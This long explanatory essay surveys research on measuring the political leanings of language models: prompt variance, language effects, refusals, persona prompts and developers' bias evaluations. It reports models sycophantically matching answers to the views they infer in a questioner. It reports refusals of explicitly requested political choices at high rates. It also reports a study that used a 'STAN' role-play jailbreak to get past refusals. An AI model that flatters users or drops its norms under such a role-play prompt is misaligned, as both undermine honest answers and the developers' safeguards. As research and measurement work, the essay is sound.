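The results of such a test vary for two reasons. The model may be undecided between answers to the same prompt, or it may give different answers to different prompts. The law of total variance separates the two:

Var(C) = E[Var(C | s)] + Var(E[C | s])

C is the coordinate on one axis, and s is a prompt version. The first term, which Debevc and colleagues call response entropy, is the variance of the answers within a prompt version, averaged over all versions. The second term, prompt sensitivity, is the variance of the average score across versions.

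Temperature changes how probability is divided among the possible answers. Before the model picks an answer, the software divides the raw scores by the temperature. At 1 the probabilities stay as the model computed them, at higher values they move closer together, and at 0 the model always gives its most probable answer. Researchers often choose 0 because, in principle, the same prompt then produces the same answer every time. Röttger and colleagues used 0 in all their experiments.

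Suppose a statement adds 0.5 to the score if the model agrees and subtracts 0.5 if it disagrees. The model agrees 60% of the time under prompt version A and 40% of the time under version B. At temperature 1, the average scores are +0.1 and -0.1, so prompt sensitivity is 0.01. Response entropy is 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24 under both versions, and the two add up to 0.25. At temperature 0, the model always agrees under A and always disagrees under B. Response entropy falls to 0 and prompt sensitivity rises to 0.25, so the total stays the same.

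The model was close to undecided, and a slightly different prompt would have reversed its answer. But a researcher who ran only version A a hundred times at temperature 0 would get the same answer each time and might wrongly conclude that the model had a firm opinion.

Tests on the four largest Gemma and Qwen models fit this account. Between temperatures 0 and 2, the total variation stayed roughly flat while the larger of its two parts became the smaller. The change was much stronger in Qwen than in Gemma, whose probabilities were already concentrated on one answer. Debevc and colleagues recommend a temperature of 1. A good reason for this choice is that the reading then uses the model's own probabilities and shows both kinds of variation. One of their reasons is that it separates personas most clearly, but their own curves show that separation shrinking steadily from 0 upwards.

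### Language as a source of error

Language was among the factors with the largest effect on the scores, often shifting a coordinate by about 0.5 to 0.8 points. The shifts did not tend to be larger in languages with less training text. Slovenian, Bulgarian and Persian moved the scores about as much as French and German did. The models also did not seem to take on different politics in each language. Debevc and colleagues think it more likely that the models apply much the same positions throughout, and that the scores shift because of translation and differences in how the models process each language.

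Switzerland offers a way to check this, because its citizens vote on the same proposals in several languages and the language regions often vote differently. In *Progressive in Principle, Centrist in Practice*, Barmettler (2026) gave nine leading models the official summaries of 48 federal referendums in German, French, Italian and Romansh. The differences between a model's German and French answers did not follow the differences between German-speaking and French-speaking voters, but 48 votes are too few to rule out a modest relationship.

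Some models' answers hardly varied by language. GPT-5.4 gave the same answer in all four languages on 98% of the votes and Claude Opus 4.6 on 94%, but Mistral Large did so on only 50%. An English-only reading may therefore describe one model well in other languages and another badly, and the English results would not show which.

### Who the model takes the questioner to be

Averaging over prompt versions cannot remove a feature that all the versions share, such as looking like a questionnaire. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, asked six models to describe the likely author of a questionnaire-style prompt. In 94% of 353 replies, the models named a researcher, pollster or academic, often because of the multiple-choice format. When asked which answer the person wanted to hear on 30 highly partisan survey questions, the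 models chose the one that Democrats prefer 75% of the time.

Törnberg and Schimmel conclude that a baseline partly reflects sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with the views it detects in its user. They have good evidence that the questioner's identity matters. On 500 partisan questions, the models' answers were closer to Democrats' than to Republicans' 70 to 77% of the time. When the prompt began with a statement that the user was a conservative Republican, the share fell to between 14 and 43%.

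It is less clear that the models were accommodating an imagined academic when the prompt did not mention the user. A model asked what the questioner wants to hear may name the answer it would give anyway. Introducing the user as a university researcher changed the results by no more than 5 percentage points, which could mean that the models had already assumed the user was one or that the description has no effect. A prompt without a persona does not say who the model should be, but the model can still infer who is asking.

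### Letting the model write before it chooses

People rarely ask a chat model to choose between "agree" and "strongly agree", so researchers have also let models write an answer and then classified it. Röttger and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and Mistral to take a clear stance in formats such as a blog post. Compared with forced choice, GPT-3.5 changed sides on 19 of the 62 PCT statements and Mistral on 23, always from agreement to disagreement. The experiment doesn't show whether forced choice had encouraged the models to agree or writing an opinion piece encouraged them to object.

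Free text was only slightly more stable. Across ten versions of the writing task, Mistral gave contradictory answers on 10 statements, compared with 14 under forced choice. Longer exchanges can make the problem worse. *PoliticsBench* (Khetan and Khetan, 2026) took eight models through role-play scenarios in which the pressure to take a side increased. The models took firmer positions than they did when asked directly, averaging 4.47 out of 5 instead of 3.08. But in the later stages, their scores on political values also varied more when the researchers paraphrased the scenario.

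Debevc and colleagues had each model write a reply to a PCT statement in English and then choose the option that matched it. The choice agreed with the stance in the text 95% of the time where both were clear, but 75% of the time for the smallest Gemma model. The Qwen models can also produce a chain of reasoning before replying. The researchers compared results with and without this reasoning in 24 combinations of model and condition, drawing an ellipse around each set of results. The ellipse was smaller with reasoning in all 24, and the median ratio of its area to that of the ellipse without reasoning was 0.51.

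Scores clustered more tightly with reasoning, but they also shifted. The economic score moved left by 0.33 points on average (95% confidence interval 0.18 to 0.56). The social score moved 0.20 points towards libertarianism on average, although one of the four models moved the other way. Because of these shifts, the tighter cluster is not a better estimate of the score without reasoning, and the two kinds of reading need separate labels.

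The comparison provides limited evidence about a baseline. The two modes used different temperatures and length limits, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the change. Also, 20 of the 24 combinations included a persona, so the shift of 0.33 is not specifically a shift in the models' default position.

The link between direct forced choice and written answers is even weaker, because only 12 prompt versions per model appear in both sets. On these versions, ordinary written answers scored 0.65 points further left and 0.72 points more libertarian than forced choice, but both confidence intervals include zero. With reasoning, the differences grew to 1.91 and 1.54 points. These results suggest that the formats are not interchangeable, but 12 pairs are too few to convert a score from one format into the other.

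### Refusals are missing data

A refusal has no place on the chart, and researchers have to decide what to do with it. The tempting solution is to enter the middle value, which keeps the table complete but pulls the score towards the centre. Take a questionnaire that scores answers from 0 (left) to 100 (right). If a model refuses a share r of the questions and its other answers average m, the recorded score is

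score = (1 - r) × m + r × 50

On Smartvote, a Swiss voting advice application, Gemini 3.1 Pro refused 83.6% of Barmettler's questions. If a model with that refusal rate averaged 20 on the questions it answered, and each refusal were scored as the middle value of 50, its overall score would be 0.164 × 20 + 0.836 × 50 = 45. A reader would take it for a moderate, although it seldom answers and is well to the left when it does. Barmettler did use the middle value for missing answers, but excluded the models that refused more than a quarter of the questions and checked that other values led to the same main result.

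Leaving refusals out is better, though it assumes that the model would have answered the questions it refused much like the rest. In the referendum test, Mistral Large refused to vote on 42% of the proposals in Romansh and voted yes on 82% of the others. Counting the refusals as no votes would reduce the yes share to about 48%. Neither figure is the true one, so readers need the refusal rate to see how uncertain the result is.

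How often a model refuses also depends on the prompt. Gemini refused 98% of the referendum questions when it received a short summary in German, but 13% when it received the full text with the arguments for and against. *Auditing Political Alignment in LLM Assistants* (Timoneda, 2026) found that refusals can depend on the user's politics too. In conversations about abortion, Claude gave strongly conservative users a position 35% of the time and hardly ever gave one to anyone else. Timoneda therefore treats refusal as a result in its own right, and counts replies that discuss the question without taking a position as refusals. For a baseline, logging these replies separately from outright refusals is more informative, since arguing both sides may be the closest a model can come to a neutral answer on a test without a neutral option.

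Researchers can show how much the missing answers could change the score by scoring them all at one extreme and then at the other. On the PCT, five missing economic answers, at about 1.11 points each, leave a range of about 5.5 points. If the whole range is left of zero, the score leans left whatever the missing answers would have been.

### Reporting the spread

Researchers should report the mean over all prompt versions with both the standard deviation and the standard error, which readers easily confuse. The standard deviation describes how far the result from a single version typically falls from the mean. The standard error measures how precisely the researchers know the mean, and it shrinks as they add versions. If 300 independently chosen versions have a standard deviation of 1.5 points, the standard error is 1.5/√300, or about 0.09. A mean of -2.0 would then be clearly left of zero,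 although about one version in eleven would still put the model on the right if the results followed a normal distribution.

The standard error covers only the kinds of prompt the researchers included. With three hundred variations on a multiple-choice question in English, they can estimate the mean to within a tenth of a point and still learn nothing about the model's answers in Italian or in a blog post.

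## Comparing the default leanings of different models

Rozado's 24 chat models from 2023 and early 2024 had an average PCT position of (-3.69, -4.19). *Political Alignment in Large Language Models* (Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues, 2026) tested 26 models that were available in late 2025, including GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Their published positions average about (-3.7, -4.3), almost the same as in Rozado's study, although developers had replaced most of their products in between.

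Each model took the PCT, 8values and a third quiz, SapplyValues, ten times. SapplyValues has 46 statements and separate axes for economics, authority and cultural progressivism. The table shows some of the average scores. Positive SapplyValues scores mean authoritarian on the authority axis and progressive on the cultural axis.

| Model | PCT economic | PCT social | SapplyValues authority | SapplyValues progressive |
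|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | -6.5 | -7.8 | +1.3 | +7.4 |
| GPT-5 | -5.4 | -6.1 | +1.7 | +5.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | -4.6 | -5.5 | +1.4 | +3.8 |
| DeepSeek V3 | -4.1 | -4.1 | +0.9 | +3.4 |
| Mistral Medium 3 | -2.5 | -3.4 | -0.2 | +2.8 |
| Command R | -1.4 | +0.6 | +0.1 | +2.7 |
| Grok 4 | -0.4 | -5.8 | -4.4 | +5.9 |

On the PCT, 25 of the 26 models (96.2%, or 96.3% in the paper's abstract) were in the left-libertarian quadrant, all except Command R. Including the seven entries from a second experiment, some of which repeat models from the first, lowers the share to 93.9% because Grok 4.1 Fast was in the right-libertarian quadrant, at (+3.0, -5.6).

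The evidence that these models lean left is stronger than the evidence that they are libertarian. Economic scores on the PCT and 8values correlated at 0.92 across the models. The PCT's social axis barely correlated with the authority axis of SapplyValues (0.03), but correlated much more strongly with its progressive axis (0.64 or 0.72; the paper reports both figures in different places). GPT-5 is strongly libertarian on the PCT, mildly authoritarian on SapplyValues, and on the liberty side of 8values, with a government score of 63. Most of these models seem to be culturally progressive, but whether they also score as libertarian on questions of authority depends on the quiz.

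The second experiment tested the effect of wording by giving seven models ten versions of the instruction, such as "What is your opinion" and "What is your view". Sakhawat and colleagues calculated the variance share (η²), the fraction of variation in scores that one factor accounts for. The choice of model accounted for 97% of the variation on the PCT's economic axis and 95% on its social axis, while wording accounted for less than 1% on each. Grok 4.1 Fast scored so far from the other models that it inflates the economic figure, but the share is still about 96% when calculated from the published means and spreads of the other six. The choice of model accounted for only 73% of the variation on the SapplyValues authority axis.

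These figures apply to small changes in one instruction. Every version listed the options in the same order and required only an answer code. The choice of model would explain far less of the variation in an experiment that also varied the persona.

### American survey questions give a less uniform picture

Peng, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Partisan Leaning*, put American survey questions to 43 models released between April 2023 and September 2024. They scored the answers on four divisive topics: the presidential election, immigration, abortion and which party handles various issues better. They classed each answer as pro-Democrat, pro-Republican or neutral, and calculated

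score = (D - R)/N × (1 - H/log₂3)

D and R are the numbers of pro-Democrat and pro-Republican answers, and N is the total number of answers. H is the entropy of the answers, which is 0 if they all fall into one category and log₂3 (about 1.58) if they are spread evenly over all three categories. A model that always favours Democrats scores +1.

Ten of the 41 models with usable results scored above 0.4, 19 scored from 0 to 0.4, and 12 scored between -0.4 and 0. Peng and colleagues call the last group centre-right. But the formula greatly reduces the scores of inconsistent models. If 60% of a model's answers favour Democrats, 20% favour Republicans and 20% are neutral, the first factor is 0.4 but the final score is only about 0.05. A model with a score near zero may therefore have a clear but inconsistent lean.

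Refusals weaken the comparison further. The average response rate was 66%, and only 45% for closed models, whose developers keep the weights private. When a model refused, the researchers asked again and told it to pretend to be "STAN", a character that ignores the model's usual norms. Some answers therefore came from a persona, which the study was designed to avoid, although most models answered much the same way with and without it.

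Peng and colleagues found no significant link between partisan lean and a model's size, region or openness, but *Large Means Left* (2025), which compared open models with German parties using the Wahl-O-Mat, found that larger models leaned further left. Pooling models from many developers could hide such a pattern within each family. Sakhawat and colleagues scored GPT-5 nano at -3.4 on the economic axis and the full GPT-5 at -5.4, but the mid-sized GPT-5 mini was further left than either, at -5.9. The smallest models may lean less, but the lean does not grow steadily with size.

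### Newer models and the exception of Grok

The pattern continued into 2026. *Левые, либертарианцы, противники евгеники* (Antipov, 2026), a Russian news report, describes a test in which 15 of 16 leading models consistently came out left-libertarian, and rewording or reordering the questions had little effect. Maxim Lott's website Tracking AI gives chatbots the PCT every day, so it has current figures.

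Recent results for Grok differ from those for other models. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* tested seven chatbots with political quizzes and found that only Grok had changed noticeably as politics in Washington shifted. On the PCT's economic axis, Grok 4 was already near the centre and Grok 4.1 Fast was on the right.

On 21 October 2026, the research team Convovo asked Grok 4.7 and GPT-6.1 Sol whom to vote for in 479 US midterm races. It told them to give one name and not to hedge. Using the published data, 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that each model answered three times per race with web search on. When they chose a major-party candidate, GPT picked the Democrat 97% of the time and Grok picked the Republican 92% of the time. Each model refused in more than a fifth of its answers. Across all answers, including refusals, GPT chose the Democrat 75% of the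 time and Grok chose the Republican 66% of the time.

The models' search results also differed. Bot Mutiny's *Grok, GPT Midterm Picks Split by Party, Study Finds* (2026) reports that Grok's results included a Christian conservative voter guide in 39% of answers. Spektrum's *US-Zwischenwahlen*, a German report, traces the slant to the choice of sources and topics. Convovo then turned search off and listed the candidates and their parties. Grok refused all three times in 441 of the 479 races, compared with 43 for GPT. Convovo made both changes at once, so this test does not show which one caused the refusals. The ChatGPT and Grok apps refused the original question, so the findings apply to developers who use the models directly.

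The models looked more moderate in a Swedish study that didn't force them to choose between set answers. *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (Chalmers University of Technology, 2026) describes the study, in which six models wrote 148,000 texts, from analyses to social media posts, about 107 Swedish political issues. The models were mostly near the middle of Swedish politics. GPT's texts were mostly neutral, while Grok's deviated significantly on migration, crime and gender. A model near the middle in Sweden could still score as left-wing on the PCT or by American standards.

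### Ordinary answers and the Washington Post test

A model's political leaning on a questionnaire might not affect its other work. Sakhawat and colleagues had their 26 models rate the slant of 1,063 news articles, and the models' political scores did not predict their rating errors. With so few models, the test could easily have missed a modest relationship.

Schaul (2026) tested models more directly for the Washington Post in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, asking them for answers of at most 30 words and recording whether each contained left-leaning arguments, right-leaning arguments or both. The questions came from *Measuring Perceived Slant*, a Dartmouth and Stanford study in which Americans made 180,126 comparisons of model answers. The participants, including Democrats, saw nearly all the leading models as left-leaning.

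*Washington Post Investigation Finds AI Chatbots Have Huge Liberal Bias* (Schorr, 2026) reports how often each model gave only left-leaning arguments: 80% of answers for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, 70% for DeepSeek, 50% for Arya (a model from the right-wing site Gab), 43% for Claude, 40% for Grok and 7% for Gemini. Grok gave only right-leaning arguments in another 33% of its answers, far more than any other model. Gemini presented both sides in the remaining 93% of its answers.

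OpenAI and Google could not reproduce the one-sided answers, and Anthropic objected that the test does not reflect how most people use its products. An independent writer then repeated the test on GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, removing one condition after another. The table shows the share of answers that gave only left-leaning arguments.

| Conditions | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.8 |
|---|---|---|
| As the Post published it | 80.0% | 43.3% |
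| No 30-word limit | 62.0% | 16.7% |
| No system prompt at all | 34.0% | 9.3% |
| No system prompt and no fringe questions | 15.8% | 0% |

Removing the word limit tests whether a model leaves out the other side for lack of space. Lack of space was often the reason, especially for Claude. But Gemini usually fit both sides into 30 words, so one-sided answers were avoidable even with the limit. Very short answers also show which argument a model keeps when it drops one, and GPT-5.5 almost always kept the left-leaning argument.

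Removing the whole system prompt tests the effect of its style instructions. The prompt included an instruction to use language at the level of a 14- or 15-year-old and the sentence "Do not give the essay a title". The word "essay" may have encouraged the model to argue for one side, as is common in essays. In further runs, the title instruction seemed to matter more than the reading-level instruction, but the difference was within the margin of error.

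The last step tests the Post's idea of what counts as a right-wing position by changing the questions. One question was whether the United States should use its military to conquer territory for resources, which few Republicans support. The writer kept only questions on which at least 30% of Democrats favoured the left-leaning answer and at least 30% of Republicans favoured the right-leaning one. GPT-5.5 had given only left-leaning arguments in about two thirds of its answers to the discarded questions. Removing those questions cut the overall share of such answers by more than half, although the model's remaining answers had not changed.

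An answer can mention both sides and still favour one, so two newer models, GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5, rescored the 95 answers per model left after the final step. They rated 72.6% of GPT-5.5's answers and 29.5% of Claude's as showing at least some leftward preference, though only 21.1% of GPT-5.5's failed to give right-leaning arguments real consideration. A second rescoring judged each answer as a whole, including its evidence, framing and recommendations, to reduce the effect of loaded questions. It rated 67.4% of GPT-5.5's answers left of centre, most of them moderately, and 81.1% of Claude's even-handed.

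Small preferences are harder to score than missing arguments, and both judges came from companies whose models they were judging, so the size of GPT-5.5's lean is less certain than its direction. The Post's headline figure greatly overstates how one-sided the model is on real partisan disputes in ordinary use, but the lean remained when the artificial conditions were removed.

### How developers test their own models

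OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (October 2025) assesses open-ended answers on five axes: whether they dismiss the user's view, escalate the user's political language, present an opinion as the model's own, cover only one side, or refuse without good reason. OpenAI reports 30% less bias in GPT-5 than in its earlier models, and estimates that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT responses show any sign of political bias.

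The second figure is low partly because most conversations with ChatGPT are not about politics. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones. The evaluation would also miss a lean that appears only when a user insists on a choice, as Convovo did. One of OpenAI's own models does the grading, and it could fail to detect a lean that it shares.

Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tests six models with pairs of prompts that ask for the same kind of help from opposite political sides, such as an argument for a Democratic policy and one for a Republican policy. A model does well if it answers both with equal depth and quality. Fortune (2025) gives scores of 97% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 94% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Llama 4.

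This method would miss a model that helps both sides equally well but agrees with one of them. Gemini 2.5 Pro may be an example. It scored highest for even-handedness but was also the furthest left and most libertarian of the 26 models that Sakhawat and colleagues tested. Llama 4 scored by far the lowest and was closer to the centre of the PCT on both axes.

The choice of grader matters too. Anthropic's main grader was Claude Sonnet 4.5, one of the models under test. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, when GPT-5 graded replies to 250 prompts as a check, its grades differed most from Sonnet 4.5's for Llama 4. GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one reply sounded helpful but did not do what the user had asked.

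Anthropic told the Post that it tests for bias before every model launch. A later Anthropic system card (the report that accompanies a new model) covers political even-handedness and election integrity in separate sections. If the even-handedness score comes from paired prompts, it has the same blind spot.

### Why so many models lean the same way

Training data could explain why many models lean left, because different developers draw on much of the same internet text. Ceren Budak of the University of Michigan told the Post that this data tends to reflect the values of Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic people. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* suggests that Grok leaned left in the Post's test because xAI had trained it on the same data as other chatbots, or on their outputs. Arya's results fit this explanation, since Gab says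 it built the model on conservative principles.

If training text alone caused the left lean, base models should already lean left. Sakhawat and colleagues tested this by comparing the base and chat versions of Llama 3. On the PCT, the base models scored (-0.6, -4.6) and (-0.5, -4.3), which would normally mean centrist on economics and strongly libertarian. A model that gives the same extreme answer to every statement gets almost the same scores, which Debevc and colleagues put at about 0 points from the centre on the economic axis and 4.4 on the social axis. The base models may have been repeating one answer, in which case their scores are weak evidence of the politics of the training text.

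Post-training is the other main suspected cause of the lean. After post-training, the larger Llama 3 model's score on the economic axis moved from -0.5 to -4.2, but the smaller model's moved only from -0.6 to -1.0. The -1.0 is uncertain, because the smaller model scored -3.7 when researchers used its written answers instead of its answer probabilities. Both models also became more culturally progressive on SapplyValues. These results are compatible with a lean that comes from human raters, but post-training also teaches a model to follow instructions, so it might only make an existing lean visible.

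Suyash Fulay and colleagues (2024) investigated two possible causes of a left lean by studying reward models, which score a chat model's replies during post-training. Reward models trained on people's preferences between replies leaned left. Those trained only to prefer true statements to false ones also showed a modest left lean, so it can arise without partisan raters. On some issues, such as climate change, the scientific consensus is closer to the position of American Democrats, which may explain this result. The true and false statements in a dataset could also differ in style or topic in ways that favour one side.

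The assistant role could also contribute. Developers train chat models to be agreeable, avoid harm, and serve users in many countries, including those where conservatives also support public healthcare. Americans may associate the resulting manner and positions with the left. This explanation is plausible, but no experiment here separates the effect of the assistant role from that of the rest of post-training.

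These causes don't make the lean inevitable, since Grok's move to the right shows that a developer can change a model's default. But a developer who wants a conservative model may still fail to produce one, as Arya's answers show.

### What neutrality would mean

In July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order intended to keep "woke" AI out of the US government. The order requires models to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools", but three months later it was still unclear how companies could comply, according to Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025). Molloy's *The Right’s “Liberal Bias” Con Is Alive and Well* (December 2026) criticised Vice President JD Vance for warning that AI developers will push their politics into every answer while apparently exempting Musk, whom Molloy calls the one developer caught doing so.

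One proposal is that a neutral model should present the main arguments and let the user choose. A study by Andrew Hall, one of the Stanford researchers behind the Post's questions, found that people preferred neutral answers even to ones that matched their own party. But it is hard to decide which arguments to include. Gemini gave arguments for and against conquering territory for resources, and it was the only model in the Post's test to give any argument in favor. Many scholars hold that a middle position is itself political and tends to benefit the stronger side. Budak considers neutrality only one value among several and worries more about harm to vulnerable people.

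A model could instead aim for the centre of public opinion, but then its answers would have to change with the country and the year. GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek argued against the death penalty, which most Americans have supported for decades and most European countries have abolished. Many Republicans used to cite the evidence that tariffs do harm, but the party has since changed its position, so a model that repeats the same evidence now can look left-wing.

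Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said in 2023 that the company would make ChatGPT's default as neutral as possible, but that the real solution was to let users personalise it, because "neutral" means different things to different people. With personalisation, the default would matter less, and the model's ability to follow a user's chosen politics would matter more.

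## Writing a persona that carries a political position

*Evaluating the Effectiveness of Persona Simulation in Opinion Prediction with GPT-4.1* (2026) divides personas into the common categories of demographic groups, characters (such as celebrities or fictional figures) and individuals. For political work, it is more useful to sort personas by how the prompt conveys the political position, because that determines how much the model has to infer.

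| Kind | Invented example | Suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Ideological label | "You are a social democrat." | Finding out what a model associates with a word |
| Paragraph of principles | "You believe the state should own essential industries, and that large inheritances are unfair." | Moving a model to a defined position |
| Biography without stated politics | "You are a retired bus driver who repairs old clocks." | Finding shifts that nobody asked for |
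| Demographic profile | "You are a 52-year-old woman from Ohio with a college degree." | Simulating groups in a survey |
| Named party or politician | "Answer as the leader of the German Greens." | Comparing answers with a published platform |
| Sample answers | "Should the minimum wage rise? Yes. Should inheritance tax fall? No." | Conveying a view without naming it |

A label leaves the most for the model to interpret. "Liberal" usually means left of centre in the United States and often means pro-market in Europe, so two models given the same label can adopt different positions. A paragraph of principles removes most of that ambiguity, but it can overlap with the questionnaire. If the paragraph includes support for public ownership of water companies, the model has little to infer when it responds to a statement about bottled water. Writers can reduce this problem by stating general principles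 and leaving out the issues that the test covers.

Demographic profiles can contain one attribute or several. *Persona Prompting as a Lens on LLM Social Reasoning* (2026) used 21 personas with a single attribute, such as "Muslim" or "15-year-old", and 12 that combined age, gender and ethnicity. A single-attribute persona shows what the model associates with that attribute. Combining attributes makes the persona more like a real survey respondent, but with either kind, the model's answers may not resemble those of the real group.

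Parties and politicians have public records that researchers can compare with a persona's answers. Bućan and colleagues describe a 2025 study by Jan Batzner and colleagues in which six commercial models answered 418 statements from voting advice applications as the leaders of German parliamentary groups. The answers moved towards the leader's party. But a model can do this by recalling the party's platform, a problem that Batzner and colleagues acknowledge, particularly for centrist parties. A politician's name may also not be enough to steer a model. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) found that extra information about a politician helped, even though the politicians were probably in the models' training data.

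### Biographies that never mention politics

The largest test of biographies is *Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models*, the follow-up to the four-model PersonaHub experiment of December 2024. Seven open models answered the PCT as each of 200,000 invented people, such as "a Sri Lankan national-level coach of athletics", giving 12.4 million answers per model. The researchers then repeated the test, once with "right leaning authoritarian" added to the descriptions and once with "left leaning libertarian", for a total of about 260 million answers. The software allowed only the four PCT options, so the models could not refuse.

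Without the added labels, most personas in every model landed in the left-libertarian quadrant. The researchers divided the chart into a grid and measured each model's coverage, which is the share of cells that contained at least one persona.

| Model | Coverage, whole chart | Coverage, authoritarian-left quadrant | Average distance from the model's mean position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 14.0% | 3.9% | 0.76 |
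| Zephyr 7B beta | 17.2% | 7.1% | 1.23 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 26.3% | 9.4% | 1.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 35.1% | 11.8% | 1.52 |
| Qwen 2.5 72B | 36.7% | 20.8% | 1.28 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 46.4% | 34.1% | 1.38 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 49.1% | 38.4% | 1.45 |

The larger models covered more of the chart, especially its authoritarian half. On average, they covered about 44% of the authoritarian-right quadrant and 31% of the authoritarian-left quadrant, compared with about 11% and 8% for the smaller models. A single persona out of 200,000 is enough to fill a cell, so coverage depends heavily on the most unusual personas, while the average distance in the last column describes typical ones. The researchers conclude that larger models also spread their personas more widely. That is true of Qwen, but the personas of Llama 3.1 70B were slightly closer together on average than those of the 8B version. The larger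 Llama model gave a few biographies more extreme positions without making the positions of most of them more varied.

The spread also depends on the set-up. In the 2024 experiment, Bernardelle and colleagues measured an average distance of 1.56 for Qwen 2.5 7B, about twice the figure from their later experiment, although both used the same persona collection and questionnaire. They cleaned and standardised the descriptions before the second experiment, but it is unclear whether this caused the change.

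They also tested three other wordings of the instruction on 20,000 personas. One told the model "You are" the persona, and another asked which position the persona would most likely take. Across these wordings, the mean position of Llama 3.1 70B moved by 0.73 points on average, compared with 0.09 when only the order of the options changed. The larger models were steadier than most of the small ones when the order of the options changed, but not when the wording changed. Differences in coverage between models largely remained after the rewording.

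The left-libertarian cluster may arise partly because a language model wrote the biographies. *LLM Generated Persona is a Promise with a Catch* (2025) simulated the US presidential elections of 2016, 2020 and 2024 using personas with increasing amounts of model-written detail. The simulated voters moved left as the detail increased, until every state voted Democratic. The personas with the least model-written detail came closest to the real results.

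Bernardelle and colleagues repeated their test with 20,000 descriptions from another collection, Nemotron-Personas-USA, and again found most personas in the left-libertarian quadrant. The result is therefore not peculiar to PersonaHub, but both collections are synthetic, so model-written biographies in general may lean that way. A small pilot with GPT-5.1 and 100 PersonaHub descriptions also produced a range of positions, so the effect is not confined to older open models.

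### The politics of an occupation

The researchers sorted the 200,000 descriptions into 15 themes by similarity of meaning to see which kinds of description changed the model's answers. The largest theme was history, with 22,901 descriptions, and the smallest was games, with 4,514. They then compared the positions in each theme with the model's overall distribution.

Business personas were further right on the economic axis, and history personas were further left. Personas in the political theme appeared unusually often in both the authoritarian-right and libertarian-left corners. Themes deviated in similar directions in the Llama and Qwen models, and more sharply in the larger models. The researchers reported these deviations as Z-scores, which also grow with the number of personas in a theme, so a high score does not necessarily mean a large shift on the chart.

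A few statements, mostly economic, accounted for much of the difference between themes. History personas agreed more than average that corporations need environmental regulation, that it is sad to see drinking water become a branded product, and that land should not be a commodity. Business personas agreed less with the last two, and more with the statement that people who refuse work should not expect society's support. Because each economic statement counts heavily in the PCT score, changing the answers to a few of them can visibly shift it. A business persona that moves right may therefore have changed little besides its answers about markets.

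Some PersonaHub biographies state a political view, so the experiment does not show that the word "historian" alone makes a model left-wing. The researchers' own examples include a socialist historian from Oxford, and the environment theme includes an organisation fighting water privatisation, which implies a view on bottled water. Isolating the effect of an occupation would require pairs of biographies that are identical except for the job. Without such pairs, the experiment shows only that a biography's whole content can shift the answers, including political hints that its writer may not have noticed.

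### Labels, topic lists and answered examples

In *Political Plasticity*, Bianchi, Tiscornia and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of giving a model the same position. They used ChatGPT to expand Lester's 20 freedom questions to 200, half on economic freedom and half on personal freedom, and checked the new questions with other models and by hand. The models answered yes or no. For each axis, the researchers subtracted the number of yes answers under a right-wing prompt from the number under a left-wing prompt, without comparing either persona to a baseline.

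In the first experiment, the system prompt contained only a label, such as an instruction to act as a political consultant taking a "left" or "right" position. The second experiment added a list of positions on nine topics, including immigration, gun control and healthcare. Both methods had little effect on most of the models, which ranged from TinyLlama 1.1B to GPT-4.1. The clear exceptions were Gemma 2 2B, GPT-5 mini and GPT-5 nano, while Mistral 7B moved mainly on personal freedom.

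Even in the exceptions, the average probability of a yes changed much less than the number of yes answers. This can happen when a model is nearly undecided, because a change from 49% to 51% reverses the recorded answer.

The topic lists may partly explain the weak result on personal freedom. The right-wing list includes support for gun ownership and the right to refuse vaccines, but also opposition to abortion and same-sex marriage. The left-wing list has the opposite position on all four. Each persona therefore favours some personal freedoms and opposes others, so a model that followed the lists faithfully might answer yes about equally often with either persona.

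In the third experiment, the researchers replaced the description with answered examples in the user's prompt. They drew four questions at random from the nine topics and answered them as a left-wing or right-wing person would. Each topic had two versions of its question, one where yes was the left-wing answer and one where no was, so that a model could not just copy a run of identical answers. This time the models shifted substantially, mostly on economic freedom. The shift grew steadily as the researchers increased the number of examples from one to nine.

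Bianchi and colleagues' third experiment changed two things at once: it moved the persona from the system prompt to the user's prompt and replaced a description with examples. It therefore can't establish that system prompts are too weak to carry a political position. Separating the effects of the two changes would require testing the same description and the same examples in both places. Bućan and colleagues put descriptions of 70 to 250 words in the system prompt, and all seven of their commercial models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, moved in the intended direction. Most of the models in Bianchi and colleagues' first three experiments were much smaller, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, and ran in compressed form.

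### When the questions are inverted

Bianchi and colleagues then reversed the test questions so that "yes" meant less freedom. If the examples had changed the models' positions, the gap in "yes" answers should have changed sign. In most models it did not, so the apparent political effect reversed, and it was larger than before. Gemma 2 2B and the two GPT-5 models were again the exceptions.

Examples can change how readily a model says yes without changing its economic position. Suppose a model says yes to 60 of 100 economic questions after right-wing examples and to 40 after left-wing ones, and that these counts stay the same when the questions are reversed. When yes means more economic freedom, this looks like a correct shift of 20 questions. When yes means less economic freedom, the right-wing examples seem to have turned the model against free markets.

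This suggests that many models were responding more to the test's format than to its content. Bianchi and colleagues offer other possibilities, including that the models had been trained on similar tests, or that training had made them less flexible when yes was the liberal answer. A general tendency to answer yes would explain the reversal but not why the effect grew, so it is probably not the whole explanation.

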